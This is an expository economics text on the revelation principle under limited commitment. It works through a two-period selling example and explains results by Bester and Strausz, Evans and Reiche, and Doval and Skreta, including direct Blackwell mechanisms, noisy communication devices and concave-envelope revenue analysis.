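Revenue is largest when the high type always gets the unit and the low type never does, which gives 2.50. Lotteries do not help, because revenue is linear in both probabilities. The best direct mechanism with observed, truthful reports is therefore the opening price of 1.1, at which every high type buys.

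An opening price of 2, which a quarter of the high types refuse, earns 2.64. That is 0.14 more than the best truthful direct mechanism earns, which would be impossible if the revelation principle held here.

Charging 2 earns the firm more than truthful reports only when δ is above two thirds. But the revelation principle covers every equilibrium outcome, not only the most profitable one, so it fails for any positive δ. The firm can get both types to buy in the first period by charging 1, and truthful reports can't reproduce that outcome because they require q(H) − q(L) ≥ δ.

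### The step that fails

The standard proof of the revelation principle builds a new mechanism that sends the buyer's message for her. In a single sale, the buyer cares only about her chance of getting the unit and her payment, and the new mechanism leaves both unchanged.

With a second period she also cares about what the firm believes. Write V(θ, p) for the second-period gain of a buyer of type θ when the firm thinks she has the high value with probability p. A low type never gains anything later, so V(L, p) is always 0. For a high type, V(H, p) is 1 when p is below one half, because the firm then charges 1, and 0 when p is above one half. If message m leaves the firm with belief p(m), a buyer who sends it gets

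θq(m) − t(m) + 0.9 × V(θ, p(m)).

In equilibrium each type sends the message that makes this sum largest. The imitating mechanism reproduces q and t for each type but not p, because a truthful report reveals the type to the firm, whereas the original message may have left it uncertain. The equilibrium inequality compares the buyer's choices under the firm's original beliefs, so it does not imply that she will report truthfully under the new ones.

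The mechanism that imitates the outcome earning 2.64 sells at a price of 2, three quarters of the time, to a buyer who reports the high value, and gives nothing to a buyer who reports the low value. First-period sales and payments are the same as before. Under the posted price, the firm believed after a refusal that the buyer had the high value with probability one half, and it charged 2 again. Under the imitating mechanism, the firm concludes from a low report that the value is low, and charges 1. A buyer with the high value gains 0.9 by reporting the low value and nothing by reporting truthfully, so she lies.

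The same thing happens when both types buy at an opening price of 1. If the firm also collected reports, a high type would gain 1 by reporting truthfully and 1.9 by reporting the low value.

According to Doval and Skreta, the standard revelation principle lets economists assume that the buyer's messages are type reports, that the firm can infer the report from what it observes, and that the report is true. Under limited commitment, making all three assumptions excludes outcomes that the firm could otherwise reach. Bester and Strausz dropped the truthfulness assumption in 2001 and restored it in a later paper by hiding the report from the firm.

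### Reports that are sometimes false

In the mechanisms that Bester and Strausz studied in 2001, the buyer sends one message, which the firm sees. The firm must honor the terms it attached to that message, but it then makes its remaining choices freely. Posted prices and Laffont and Tirole's menus are mechanisms of this kind.

Evans and Reiche (2007) restate the theorem in *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*. An equilibrium is incentive-efficient if the firm could not earn more without changing some type's payoff. For any such equilibrium of a mechanism of this kind, some direct mechanism has an equilibrium that gives each type of buyer the same payoff and the firm at least as much. Truthful reporting is optimal for the buyer in that equilibrium, but the buyer may sometimes misreport.

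In the outcome that earns 2.64, the firm offers the unit at 2 to a buyer who reports the high value and offers nothing to a buyer who reports the low value. Low types report truthfully. High types report truthfully three quarters of the time and otherwise claim the low value. A high type gets zero surplus either way, so truth-telling and lying are both optimal for her.

Some high types must lie for the same reason that a quarter of them must refuse the posted price. If they all reported truthfully, the firm would charge 1 after a report of the low value, and every high type would then want to make that report.

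The proof of the theorem uses the fact that an equilibrium with many messages is a mixture of equilibria with fewer. Suppose that buyers can refuse the price of 2 by pressing "no thanks" or by closing the app. Of 100 buyers, 50 high types buy, 10 high and 10 low types press "no thanks", and 20 high and 10 low types close the app. The firm believes that the probability of a high value is 1 after a purchase, one half after "no thanks", and two thirds after a closed app. It charges 2 in the second period in every case, so no buyer gains anything, and revenue is 1 + 1.44 = 2.44.

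These 100 buyers behave like an even mixture of two simpler populations:

| | High types who buy | Press "no thanks" | Close the app | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three messages | 50 | 10 high, 10 low | 20 high, 10 low | 2.44 |
| Without closing the app | 60 | 20 high, 20 low | none | 2.64 |
| Without "no thanks" | 40 | none | 40 high, 20 low | 2.24 |

Each simpler pattern is itself an equilibrium. The firm's belief after each remaining message is the same as before, so its later price is still optimal. Each buyer type uses only messages that were already optimal for her, so she has no reason to deviate. The firm's revenue with three messages is the average of its revenues in the two simpler equilibria, so at least one of them earns it at least as much.

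The argument extends to any finite number of types. The firm's beliefs after each message, weighted by how often that message is sent, must average to its initial belief. If there are more messages than types, some subset with no more messages than types can be reweighted so that its beliefs also average to the initial belief. The economist can drop the other messages and rename each remaining one after a type. Evans and Reiche note that the marriage theorem guarantees a naming in which every type sends the message named after her with positive probability. Since no type sends a message that is worse for her than another, honest reporting must be optimal.

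The theorem turns an open-ended search into a well-defined one. With two types, the economist needs to consider only two messages, the terms attached to each, and the probability that each type lies. Solving the problem is still laborious because the economist does not know in advance which incentive constraints will bind and has to try every combination, as Laffont and Tirole did for two types in 1987.

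### Where the theorem stops

The proof compares the number of messages with the number of types, so it requires finitely many types. The theorem therefore does not cover the many standard models in which a regulator or seller faces a value that can lie anywhere in an interval.

The theorem also covers only equilibria on the Pareto frontier, in which the firm earns the most that is compatible with the buyer's payoffs. This restriction is usually harmless when the aim is to find the firm's best plan for a single sale. With many periods, however, Bester and Strausz apply the theorem one period at a time, so the equilibrium must also be on the frontier in every later period, whatever has happened before. Doval and Skreta point out that this implicitly limits the analysis to equilibria with a Markov structure, in which past events matter only through their effect on the current situation, such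 as the firm's belief.

If the relationship has no last period, the firm's best equilibrium may not have that structure, as Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere showed in 1989 for the seller of a durable good. The seller may keep its price high because buyers would respond to any cut by expecting low prices from then on. This deters the seller only if it would earn little after a cut. Assuming that the seller always does as well as possible rules out that outcome.

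The theorem also requires a single buyer. In *Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle*, Bester and Strausz (2000) showed that it fails with several agents, even if only one of them has private information. Evans and Reiche describe the counterexample. A decision maker chooses a number and would like it to be 0 if an informed agent is of type A and 2 if the agent is of type B. The two types are equally likely, and the agent's ideal numbers are 0.5 for type A and 1.5 for type B. The decision maker and the informed agent each lose the square of the distance between the number and their ideal. A second, uninformed agent wants the number to be 1 and loses ten times the square of the distance.

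With three messages, type A sends "low" half the time, type B sends "high" half the time, and both send "middle" otherwise. The decision maker responds to "low" with 0, "middle" with 1 and "high" with 2. The response is always 0.5 from the informed agent's ideal, so that agent loses 0.25. The decision maker loses 0.5 on average and the second agent loses 5.

This too is an even mixture of two simpler equilibria. If the types separate completely, the decision maker loses nothing and the second agent loses 10. If they pool, the decision maker loses 1 and the second agent loses nothing. Moving from the mixture to either of these makes one of the two worse off, and so does moving to any other equilibrium with two messages. With a single agent, the economist could choose the simpler equilibrium that the firm prefers.

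Payments can fix the problem in this example. The decision maker and the second agent lose a total of 1 under pooling, compared with 5.5 under three messages, so the second agent could pay the decision maker in advance to accept pooling. Evans and Reiche prove that the theorem extends to several agents if they can make such payments and only one has private information. If two agents have private information, the theorem fails again. In their example, the firm can get one agent to reveal his type only by sometimes taking actions that it would choose only when unsure about the other agent. The other agent must therefore hide part of the truth, and hiding the best amount takes three messages even though that agent has only two types.

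### A noisy channel between the buyer and the firm

A buyer who randomises adds noise to what the firm learns. In *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication* (working paper 2003, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2007), Bester and Strausz let the contract add the noise instead. The buyer reports to a communication device, which could be a trusted person or software. The device then sends the firm a message drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on the report. The firm and the buyer agree on these probabilities beforehand, and the firm never sees the report.

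Truth-telling is then sufficient again. Take any equilibrium with any device, and suppose that a buyer of type i sends report k with probability q(i, k), after which the device sends message h with probability β(k, h). Build a new device that asks for the buyer's type and sends message h with probability

q(i, 1) × β(1, h) + q(i, 2) × β(2, h) + …

The new device randomises for the buyer. Each type generates the same messages with the same probabilities as before, so the firm draws the same conclusion from each message and makes the same choices after it. Misreporting to the new device therefore has the same effect as copying another type's strategy in the original equilibrium, and no type could gain from that. This works because the new mechanism also reproduces the firm's information.

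In the selling example, the buyer reports her value to the device. If she reports the high value, the device announces "sale" three quarters of the time, and she gets the unit at 2. The rest of the time it announces "no sale", as it always does if she reports the low value. After "no sale", the firm believes the two types are equally likely, so it charges 2 again. Every buyer tells the truth, and the firm earns 2.64.

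In other settings, the firm earns more with a noisy device than it can with a randomising agent. Bester and Strausz show this with a firm that can commit to a wage but not to the speed of work it will demand. Half of the workers are less productive and half are more productive. At speed y, a less productive worker brings the firm a gain of 10y − y² and bears a cost of y²/5, while a more productive worker brings a gain of 10y − y²/4 and bears a cost of y²/6. If the firm believes a worker is less productive with probability p, it demands a speed of 20/(1 + 3p), which is 5 when it is sure the worker is less productive and 20 when it is sure the worker is more productive.

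| What the firm learns | Speeds demanded | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Every worker's type, from truthful reports | 5 or 20 | 26.25 |
| Nothing | 8 | 27.20 |
| Reports that less productive workers falsify half of the time | 5 or 10 | 27.50 |
| Messages from the best noisy device | 5 or 13.3 | 28.70 |

With truthful reports, the firm pays a more productive worker 67.5, because it will demand a speed of 20. The firm does better if it learns nothing. In the best arrangement where the firm sees the reports, less productive workers claim to be more productive half of the time. They do so only if both reports leave them equally well off, so the firm sets wages of 5 and 20.

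The best device correctly passes on every report from a more productive worker, but it labels about a fifth of the less productive workers as productive. The wages are about 6.02 and 31.20. A less productive worker gains 1.02 if the device sends the correct message and loses 4.01 if it does not, so her average gain is zero. If she chose the message herself, she would never choose the one that gives her a loss of 4.01. With a device, only her average gain across messages matters, so the firm has more freedom in setting the terms. This requires the worker to accept the contract before the device sends its message and to have no chance to quit afterwards.

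The device also makes these problems easier to solve. Bester and Strausz assume that types can be ranked, so that a more productive worker always finds it easier to work faster. The constraints that matter are then the ones from full commitment, which keep each type from wanting to imitate the type just below. With ten types, an economist faces 19 constraints instead of 100. When the firm sees the reports directly, the economist can't tell in advance which constraints will bind, even if types are ranked. In the worker example, the less productive type's incentive constraint binds if workers falsify their own reports, but the more productive type's binds if the device adds the noise.

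Bester and Strausz show that an optimal contract for ranked types needs at most 2n − 1 messages for n types, and often only n. This limits how many messages are needed, but not what they should be. In a general problem, an economist would still have to search over every possible set of messages the firm could receive, even though the buyer can report her type truthfully.

Their model also has only one round of communication. Doval and Skreta note that this leaves open whether type reports suffice when the parties keep dealing with each other. By the second period, the buyer also knows what she told the device in the first, and the firm does not. If her behaviour depends on that report, a device that imitates her would have to ask about her past reports as well as her type.

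### The firm's future self

The idea of a device between the parties goes back to Myerson's 1982 paper on principal–agent problems. Forges, Koessler and Salamanca (2024), in *Interacting mechanisms*, say that agents in the problems that paper covers have private information and also choose actions. Economists call the first difficulty adverse selection and the second moral hazard, meaning that someone takes an action that a contract cannot fix. Myerson's mediator collects reports and recommends actions, and agents must find it optimal to report honestly and follow the recommendations.

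Limited commitment fits this description if we treat the second-period firm as a separate agent. The first-period firm then faces a buyer who knows her value and a second-period firm whose prices it cannot contract on. It must give the buyer an incentive to report truthfully and the second-period firm an incentive to follow the recommendation.

Noise helps because the future firm will follow a recommendation only if doing so is best given its beliefs. In the selling example, today's firm would like its future self to charge 2 whatever happens. If the mediator revealed every type, the future firm would cut its price for the 20 low types in every 100 buyers. The mediator can prevent this by recommending a price of 2 for both those 20 low types and 20 of the high types. The future firm then earns an average of 1 per buyer from either price, so it has no reason to disobey.

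*Optimal linear-payment auction design with aftermarket collaboration* (2026) uses this approach to analyse a seller who cannot commit to the effort she will make after an auction. A trustworthy mediator runs the auction and publishes signals afterwards, so the analysis can rely on truthful reports.

Myerson's version also suggests an answer to the question that Bester and Strausz left open, because each message could be a recommended action. That works well when the firm has few actions to choose from, but in repeated selling the "action" is everything the firm will do from the next period on. Doval and Skreta explain that if there is a last period, an economist can still work out the recommendations by starting there, where the firm's choice has no later consequences, and moving backwards. If there is no last period, today's messages would have to refer to tomorrow's mechanism, which is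 itself defined by its messages, and those would have to refer to the mechanism after that, and so on without end.

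## A mechanism that tells the firm only a belief

This regress disappears if the firm receives a belief about the buyer instead of a recommendation. In the selling example, a belief is a single number, the probability that the buyer has the high value. Its meaning does not depend on any mechanism or on how many periods remain. Given that number, tomorrow's firm chooses whatever is best for itself. Doval and Skreta proved in the 2022 *Econometrica* version of their paper that a firm never needs any other kind of message.

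### The game

A firm and a buyer deal with each other for several periods, possibly without end. The buyer learns her type before the first period, and it never changes. Each period then runs as follows:

1. Both sides see the result of a public lottery, such as a random number between 0 and 1.
2. The firm offers a mechanism.
3. The buyer accepts or refuses. If she refuses, she gets a fixed outside option (in the selling example, no unit and no payment) and the period ends.
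4. If she accepts, she sends an input message, which the firm never sees.
5. The mechanism draws an output message and an allocation, with probabilities that depend on the input message. Both sides see the output message and the allocation.

The allocation is what the buyer gets and pays. The firm must carry out the mechanism it has offered, but it promises nothing about the next one. The firm remembers its offers, the buyer's acceptances and refusals, and every output message and allocation. The buyer remembers all of this and her own input messages.

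A posted price is a mechanism of this kind. Its input messages are "buy" and "don't buy", and the allocation reveals which one the buyer sent. Laffont and Tirole's menus are also examples, as are noisy devices like Bester and Strausz's, which hide the input message from the firm.

The model is more general than the selling example. Payoffs can depend on the whole sequence of allocations, money need not change hands, and past allocations can limit later ones, as when a seller has already sold a durable good. The firm must choose its message sets from a fixed collection because, by Russell's paradox, the collection of all conceivable mechanisms is not a set. The theorem holds for any such fixed collection.

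Output messages are public so that the buyer is the only one with private information. If only the firm saw them, its next offer would signal what it had learned. Doval and Skreta leave that case open.

### The disclosure rule and the allocation rule

A direct Blackwell mechanism asks the buyer for her type and returns a belief to the firm. The 2022 paper calls it a canonical mechanism. The other name refers to the statistician David Blackwell, who compared experiments by how much they reveal. It has two parts:

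- The disclosure rule, β, gives the probability of each belief for each reported type. Write β(p|H) for the probability that a high report produces the belief p.
- The allocation rule, α, gives the probability of each allocation for each belief.

The buyer's report can affect the allocation only through the firm's belief. If a high report and a low report happen to produce the same belief, the two buyers face the same terms.

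The three main selling schemes in the example can all take this form:

| First-period scheme | Belief after a high report | Belief after a low report | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 1, everyone buys | 0.8 | 0.8 | the unit for 1 |
| Price of 1.1, all high types buy | 1 | 0 | at belief 1, the unit for 1.1; at belief 0, nothing |
| Price of 2, three quarters of high types buy | 1 with probability 3/4, otherwise 1/2 | 1/2 | at belief 1, the unit for 2; at belief 1/2, nothing |

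An ordinary direct mechanism is the special case in which the disclosure rule always reveals the type, as in the second row.

The mechanism can output only beliefs that are consistent with Bayes' rule, because the firm knows the disclosure rule and can check them. In the third row, 60 of every 100 buyers produce the belief 1, and all of them are high types. The other 40 produce the belief 1/2, and 20 of them are high types. The average belief, weighted by how often each belief arises, must equal the prior, and here it does, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.8. Economists call this requirement Bayes plausibility.

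The theorem says that any perfect Bayesian equilibrium of the game, with any collection of message sets, has a counterpart with the same outcome. "Outcome" here means the probability of each type together with each sequence of allocations. In the counterpart:

- the firm offers only direct Blackwell mechanisms;
- every type that the firm still considers possible accepts the mechanism and reports truthfully;
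- the belief that the mechanism outputs is the belief that the firm then holds;
- the buyer's behaviour depends only on her type and on what both sides have seen.

*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of two research traditions, states that it is enough to consider mechanisms whose output encodes the principal's belief about the agent's type. Unlike Bester and Strausz's 2001 theorem, this result covers every equilibrium, including those in which the firm could do better without hurting the buyer, and allows relationships with no last period.

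### Dropping the buyer's past messages

The proof starts from the usual imitation argument, which works only if the buyer's messages do not depend on what she told earlier mechanisms.

Two high-value buyers with the same public record may have sent different private messages in the past. The firm treats them alike because it sees only the record, and their old messages do not change what the good is worth to them. Each could copy the other's behavior from now on, so they must expect the same payoff, and each is indifferent between her own plan and the other's.

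The firm may still care which plan the buyers follow. Suppose 80 high-value buyers with the same record face a price of 2 in the last period. The 60 who earlier sent message A buy, and the 20 who sent B refuse. If all 80 behaved like those who sent B, the firm would sell nothing.

Doval and Skreta therefore give every high-value buyer the average of the two plans, so each of the 80 buys with probability 3/4. The buyers accept this because they are indifferent between the plans. The firm expects the same sales as before and learns just as much about a buyer's value from a purchase or refusal.

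In a longer relationship, the same replacement has to work in every later period. The weights in the average are the probabilities that the firm assigns to the buyer's past messages, and these change over time. In their *Supplement to "Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment"* (2022), Doval and Skreta recompute the weights after each public history. They then show by induction that the probabilities of all outcomes and the firm's beliefs about the type stay the same, so the firm's original strategy is still optimal.

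Once past messages can be ignored, a mechanism that asks only for the buyer's type can reproduce her behavior in any period. This settles the question that Bester and Strausz's one-period model left open. It also means the firm gains nothing by asking a buyer what she told an earlier mechanism. As Doval and Skreta put it, the firm cannot "peek into his past mechanisms", because no scheme can elicit that information in a way that affects anyone's payoff.

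### Replacing every output message with a belief

The firm forms a belief about the buyer when it sees an output message and an allocation. We would like to replace the message with that belief, but two messages can lead to the same belief and still have different consequences.

Two messages that leave the firm with the same belief may come with different allocations. Suppose that the messages "red" and "green" both leave the firm with the belief 1/2, but a buyer who gets "red" receives the unit and a buyer who gets "green" does not. The new mechanism outputs 1/2 in both cases and uses a lottery to decide whether the buyer receives the unit, so the allocation rule must be able to randomise.

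Two messages that leave the firm with the same belief may also lead to different behaviour in the next period. At the belief 1/2, the firm earns the same from a price of 1 as from a price of 2, so there can be an equilibrium in which it charges 2 after "red" and 1 after "green". Suppose the opening price is 1.775 and, in every 100 buyers, 60 of the 80 high types accept it. The remaining 20 high types and the 20 low types get nothing. Of these, 15 of each type see "red" and 5 of each type see "green". A high type who does not buy has a one-in-four chance of the later discount, worth 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.225, which is what she would gain by buying at 1.775.

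The new mechanism outputs the belief 1/2 for all 40 buyers who get nothing. The public lottery at the start of the next period then selects a price of 2 with probability 3/4 and a price of 1 with probability 1/4.

A public lottery can replace the choice between "red" and "green", even though the original mechanism could base that choice on the buyer's report and the lottery's odds must be the same for every type. Both messages lead to the same belief, so the ratio of high to low types is the same in both groups. In the example, "red" goes to 15 of the 20 high types and 15 of the 20 low types, so each type receives it with probability 3/4.

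In general, write μ(θ) for the prior probability of type θ, τ(s) for the overall probability of message s, and p(θ) for the belief that follows it. Bayes' rule gives

β(s|θ) = τ(s) × p(θ)/μ(θ).

If two messages s and s′ lead to the same belief, dividing one equation by the other gives β(s|θ)/β(s′|θ) = τ(s)/τ(s′) for every type with positive probability under that belief. So once the firm holds the belief, it learns nothing more about the type from knowing which message was sent. By the same reasoning, the allocation rule can ignore the report and use only the belief.

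The public lottery is also used at the start of the first period. In some equilibria, the firm randomises between two mechanisms that amount to the same direct Blackwell mechanism but have different consequences if the buyer refuses. A single mechanism cannot have both consequences, so Doval and Skreta let the result of the lottery stand for the mechanism that the firm would have offered.

### Assuming that the buyer takes part

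In a single sale, an economist can assume that every buyer takes part, because the mechanism can include the option to receive nothing and pay nothing. In a repeated relationship, staying out also affects what the firm believes and what it offers next.

The new mechanism must reproduce these effects for a buyer who used to refuse. It gives her the outside option and outputs the belief the firm would have formed after her refusal. The next public lottery then gives her the same chances of each later offer as before, so she is no worse off taking part.

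Now no buyer refuses in equilibrium, so Bayes' rule does not determine what the firm would believe if one did. The economist can choose the belief that makes refusing least attractive. In the example, the firm believes anyone who refuses is a high type and charges 2 in the second period, so refusing is worth nothing to either type. This is also why Doval and Skreta treat participation as a decision outside the mechanism. Beliefs inside the mechanism must average to the prior, but the belief after a refusal need not, because refusals never happen in equilibrium.

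The theorem requires participation only from types that the firm still considers possible. The proof deletes any input message that only ruled-out types would use, so the firm never sees an output it had thought impossible. A ruled-out type can be present only if she departed from her equilibrium strategy earlier, and the deletion makes that departure less attractive.

Restricting the firm to direct Blackwell mechanisms also removes some of its opportunities to deviate. The restriction would act as a hidden form of commitment if it held the firm to a plan that it would otherwise abandon. Doval and Skreta explain in their 2020 draft why this does not happen. The construction works after every history, including those that follow a deviation, so the firm could gain at least as much from a direct Blackwell mechanism as from a more elaborate one.

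### The firm's problem as a maximisation

We can now find the firm's best equilibrium in the two-period example by choosing one first-period mechanism. Let q(p) be the probability that the buyer gets the unit when the belief is p, and let x(p) be her expected payment. We already know the second-period price for each belief. It is 2 if p is above one half, 1 if p is below one half, and either 1 or 2 if p equals one half. At that price, R(θ, p) is what type θ pays in the second period and V(θ, p), as before, is what she gains.

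The firm chooses β, q and x to maximise its expected revenue,

Σ μ(θ) β(p|θ) [x(p) + 0.9 R(θ, p)], summed over types and beliefs,

subject to three kinds of constraint. Let U(θ) be the truthful payoff of type θ, which is Σ β(p|θ) [θq(p) − x(p) + 0.9 V(θ, p)], summed over beliefs.

- Participation: U(θ) ≥ 0 for each type.
- Incentive compatibility: U(θ) ≥ Σ β(p|θ′) [θq(p) − x(p) + 0.9 V(θ, p)] for each type θ and each false report θ′.
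- Bayes plausibility: every belief p that the mechanism outputs satisfies p = 0.8β(p|H) / [0.8β(p|H) + 0.2β(p|L)].

Sequential rationality needs no separate constraint, because R and V are computed from a later price that is already optimal for the firm at belief p. When the belief is one half, two prices are optimal, and the economist can pick the one that today's firm prefers. Doval and Skreta set up the same problem for a durable good, where the later terms count only if the good is still unsold. Here the firm has a new unit to sell in each period.

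The buyer's behaviour has now become a list of inequalities, as it is under full commitment.

Payments drop out in the same way as in a single sale. Let Q(H) and Q(L) be the probabilities that a high and a low report lead to a first-period sale, and let D be the probability that a low report leads to a later price of 1. The low type pays her full value, Q(L), on average. A high type who reports the low value would gain Q(L) today and 0.9D later, so the firm must leave her that much. Expected revenue is then

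1.6 Q(H) − 0.6 Q(L) + 1.44 − 0.54 D.

The first two terms are the revenue from a single sale, and 1.44 is the value of selling to every high type at a price of 2 in the second period. The last term is the cost of the later discount, which is the low type's probability times 0.9 times her virtual value of −3.

If the firm could ignore Bayes plausibility, it would set Q(H) = 1, Q(L) = 0 and D = 0 and earn 3.04, as under full commitment. But those sales would reveal every low type, so D would be 1 and revenue would fall to 2.50.

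### Reading the best mechanism off a curve

Bayes plausibility lets us rewrite revenue as an average over beliefs. A belief p that arises with probability τ contributes τ × v(p), where

v(p) = q(p) × [2p − 3(1 − p)] + 0.9 × [2p − 3(1 − p)d(p)],

and d(p) is 1 if the later price is 1 and 0 if it is 2. In the first period, the firm should sell at any belief for which 2p − 3(1 − p) is positive, which means any p above 0.6.

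| Belief p | First-period sale | Later price | v(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 1 | −2.70 |
| just below 1/2 | no | 1 | −0.45 |
| 1/2 | no | 2 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | either | 2 | 1.08 |
| 0.8 | yes | 2 | 2.44 |
| 1 | yes | 2 | 3.80 |

Plotted against the belief, the curve rises in a straight line from −2.70 to −0.45, jumps to 0.90 at one half, then rises gently to 1.08 at 0.6 and steeply to 3.80.

The firm does not lose money on anyone, even where v is negative. At belief 0 it collects 1 from a low type in the second period, but v(0) also subtracts the rents that the discount forces it to leave to high types, so v(0) = 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7.

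Suppose the mechanism outputs two beliefs, one on either side of 0.8. Bayes plausibility fixes how often each arises, and the firm's revenue is the average of the two values, weighted by those frequencies. On the graph, this is the height at 0.8 of the straight line joining the two points. The firm's maximum revenue is therefore the height at 0.8 of the concave envelope, the line a string would follow if stretched tightly over the top of the curve. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow used this construction in 2011 to study how a sender who chooses what to reveal can persuade a receiver. Here, as Doval and Skreta observe in their slides, the sender is the firm today and the receiver is the same firm tomorrow.

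The string touches the curve at beliefs 0, 1/2 and 1. The prior of 0.8 lies between 1/2 and 1, so the mechanism should output those two beliefs. They average to 0.8 if belief 1 arises with probability 0.6 and belief 1/2 with probability 0.4. Revenue is

0.6 × 3.80 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 2.64.

The curve also gives the revenue from the other schemes. If the mechanism reveals nothing, the belief stays at 0.8 and the firm earns 2.44. If it reveals everything, the belief becomes either 0 or 1, and the firm earns 0.8 × 3.80 − 0.2 × 2.70 = 2.50.

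Only high types can produce belief 1, so 0.8 × β(1|H) = 0.6 and β(1|H) = 3/4. The best mechanism is therefore the noisy device described earlier, which sells at a price of 2 to three quarters of the buyers who report the high value. Its announcements of "sale" and "no sale" become the beliefs 1 and 1/2.

We left the low type's incentive constraint out of the calculation, so we need to check it. If she reported the high value, she would pay 2 with probability 3/4 for a unit worth 1 to her, and lose 0.75 on average, so she tells the truth. The high type gets zero from either report, so telling the truth is optimal for her too.

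Every equilibrium of every mechanism has a counterpart of this form, so the firm can earn at most 2.64 in the example, even with lotteries or longer menus.

A shop could carry out this mechanism by deliberately stocking too few units. Of every 80 customers who ask for the unit at 2, 20 leave without it, and the shop's records do not distinguish them from the 20 who never wanted it at that price. In *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good*, Doval and Skreta (2019) compare this kind of rationing, in which buyers report truthfully, with a posted price that some high-value buyers refuse, as low-value buyers would. Both schemes slow the fall in the seller's belief that the buyer has a high value after a period without a sale, and both earn the seller the same amount.

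### Why today's firm and tomorrow's firm disagree

At the belief 1/2, tomorrow's firm is indifferent between charging 1 and 2, but its choice matters to today's firm because v(1/2) is 0.90 if the later price is 2 and −0.45 if it is 1.

The two calculations differ because tomorrow's firm counts only the 20 high types who went without a unit, while today's firm counts all 80, since any of them could join that group by reporting the low value. To get them to report truthfully, today's firm would have to leave each of them a rent worth 0.9. The low type's virtual value is therefore −3 for today's firm, whatever belief the mechanism outputs, and 1 − (1/2)/(1/2) × 1 = 0 for tomorrow's firm.

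With full commitment, today's firm would fix the later price at 2 for every belief. This would raise the curve at beliefs below one half, so that it started from 0 instead of −2.70. The best mechanism would then reveal every type and earn 0.8 × 3.80 = 3.04. Limited commitment therefore hurts the firm only by lowering the value of beliefs below one half, and the firm avoids those beliefs by leaving some high types unserved.

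Because the low type's virtual value depends on the prior, each prior needs its own curve. If 60 per cent of buyers had the high value, the low type's virtual value would be 1 − (0.6/0.4) × 1 = −0.5. The curve would start at −0.45, and the string would run straight from belief 0 to belief 1. The firm would maximise revenue by learning every buyer's type, opening at a price of 1.1 and earning 2.10. If it used the old curve at 0.6, it would choose semi-separation and earn only 1.48.

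In other problems, the economist may not know in advance which constraints bind, or may be unable to eliminate payments. *Constrained Information Design* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) provides a method for these cases. The economist adds the participation and incentive constraints to the objective, each weighted by a Lagrange multiplier that measures how much the firm would gain if the constraint were looser. This leaves Bayes plausibility as the only separate constraint, and the economist then draws the concave envelope of the new objective. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) points out that the multipliers depend on the prior.

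In the example, if the firm could leave the high type one unit less than she needs to report truthfully, it would collect 1 more from 80 per cent of buyers, so the multiplier on her incentive constraint is 0.8. If it could leave the low type one unit below her outside option, it could charge both types 1 more, so the multiplier on her participation constraint is 1. Putting these multipliers into the objective gives v(p) again.

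Doval and Skreta also show that with n types, every mechanism has a counterpart that outputs at most n(n + 1) + 1 beliefs and gives everyone the same payoffs. With two types this limit is seven, although the example needs only two beliefs.

### A continuum of types

The proof so far assumes countably many types, which excludes standard models such as Laffont and Tirole's model of regulation, where the firm's cost can be any number in an interval. The argument about messages and beliefs still applies, but the game becomes hard to define.

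A firm in this game can choose its mechanism at random, and the buyer's response can depend on every mechanism she has seen. To calculate expected payoffs, we must assign probabilities to sets of mechanisms. With a continuum of types, each mechanism is a function with a continuum of possible inputs, and Robert Aumann proved in 1961 that no suitable way of assigning probabilities to all such functions exists. Other economists avoid the problem by allowing only sufficiently well-behaved mechanisms, but that does not work here because the proof builds each new mechanism by combining an old one with the buyer's strategy, and the result may fall outside the permitted class.

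Doval and Skreta instead remove the firm from the list of players. They fix a plan that specifies a mechanism for every public history. The plan defines an ordinary game for the buyer alone, and her strategy does not need to specify how she would respond to mechanisms outside the plan. To account for the firm's incentives, they impose a condition on the plan. At each point, every other mechanism the firm might offer must have some admissible continuation that leaves the firm no better off than under the plan. Which continuations are admissible depends only on the firm's current belief and on past allocations. In this framework, direct Blackwell mechanisms again reach every outcome that any mechanism can reach.

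With a continuum of types, the firm's maximisation problem keeps the same form but is much harder to solve. A belief is then a whole probability distribution, and the firm's revenue depends on more than the distribution's average. With only two types, a belief is a point on a line, so we can draw revenue as a curve. Doval and Skreta set up the continuum problem for a seller of a durable good but do not solve it in general, because the existing tools of information design do not cover it.

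## The revelation principle when the buyer's value changes over time

In the selling example, a buyer who values the unit at 2 today also values it at 2 tomorrow. Many customers' values change over time. A passenger who is late for a flight will pay more for a ride than she would the following week. A worker's earning power also rises and falls over a career.

Economists who study limited commitment have mostly assumed that the buyer's value is fixed, and Doval and Skreta see a good reason for this. When the value is fixed, there is a fixed amount to learn about the buyer, and the firm has to weigh what it gains by using that information now against what it loses later. If the value can change, the firm's information also goes out of date.

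Suppose that a buyer with the high value keeps it in the next period with probability 0.9, and a buyer with the low value moves up to the high value with probability 0.2. A firm that is certain today that a buyer has the low value will put the probability of a high value in the next period at 0.2. If the firm learns nothing more, that probability rises to 0.34, then 0.44, then 0.51. By the fourth period, the firm will charge 2 again, whereas it would have charged 1 forever if values were fixed.

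### Markov environments

The theorem for changing values covers what economists call Markov environments, after the mathematician Andrei Markov, who studied processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. Doval and Skreta take the term from a 2014 paper by Alessandro Pavan, Ilya Segal and Juuso Toikka and use a version of it with three conditions:

- The buyer's type tomorrow depends only on her type today, today's allocation and chance.
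- Each side's total payoff is the discounted sum of its payoffs in the separate periods.
- The payoff in each period depends only on that period's type and allocation.

The modified selling example meets all three conditions. The chance of a high value tomorrow is 0.9 or 0.2, depending only on today's value. The buyer adds up her gains from the two periods, and her gain from a unit tomorrow depends only on tomorrow's value and price.

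The condition on types allows today's allocation to affect tomorrow's type, as when a free trial raises a buyer's value for the product. It also allows the probabilities of type changes to differ from one period to the next, as when the risk of losing earning power grows with age.

A ski resort that sells passes every winter and every summer may break the condition on types. A family's value for next winter's pass depends on how much it liked the resort last winter, and its value for the summer pass in between does little to predict that. A subscriber who judges a year of service by its worst month breaks the condition on total payoffs, because her payoff is a minimum rather than a sum. The condition that each payoff depends only on the current period fails for a patient whose benefit from treatment today depends on how ill she was last month as well as how ill she is now.

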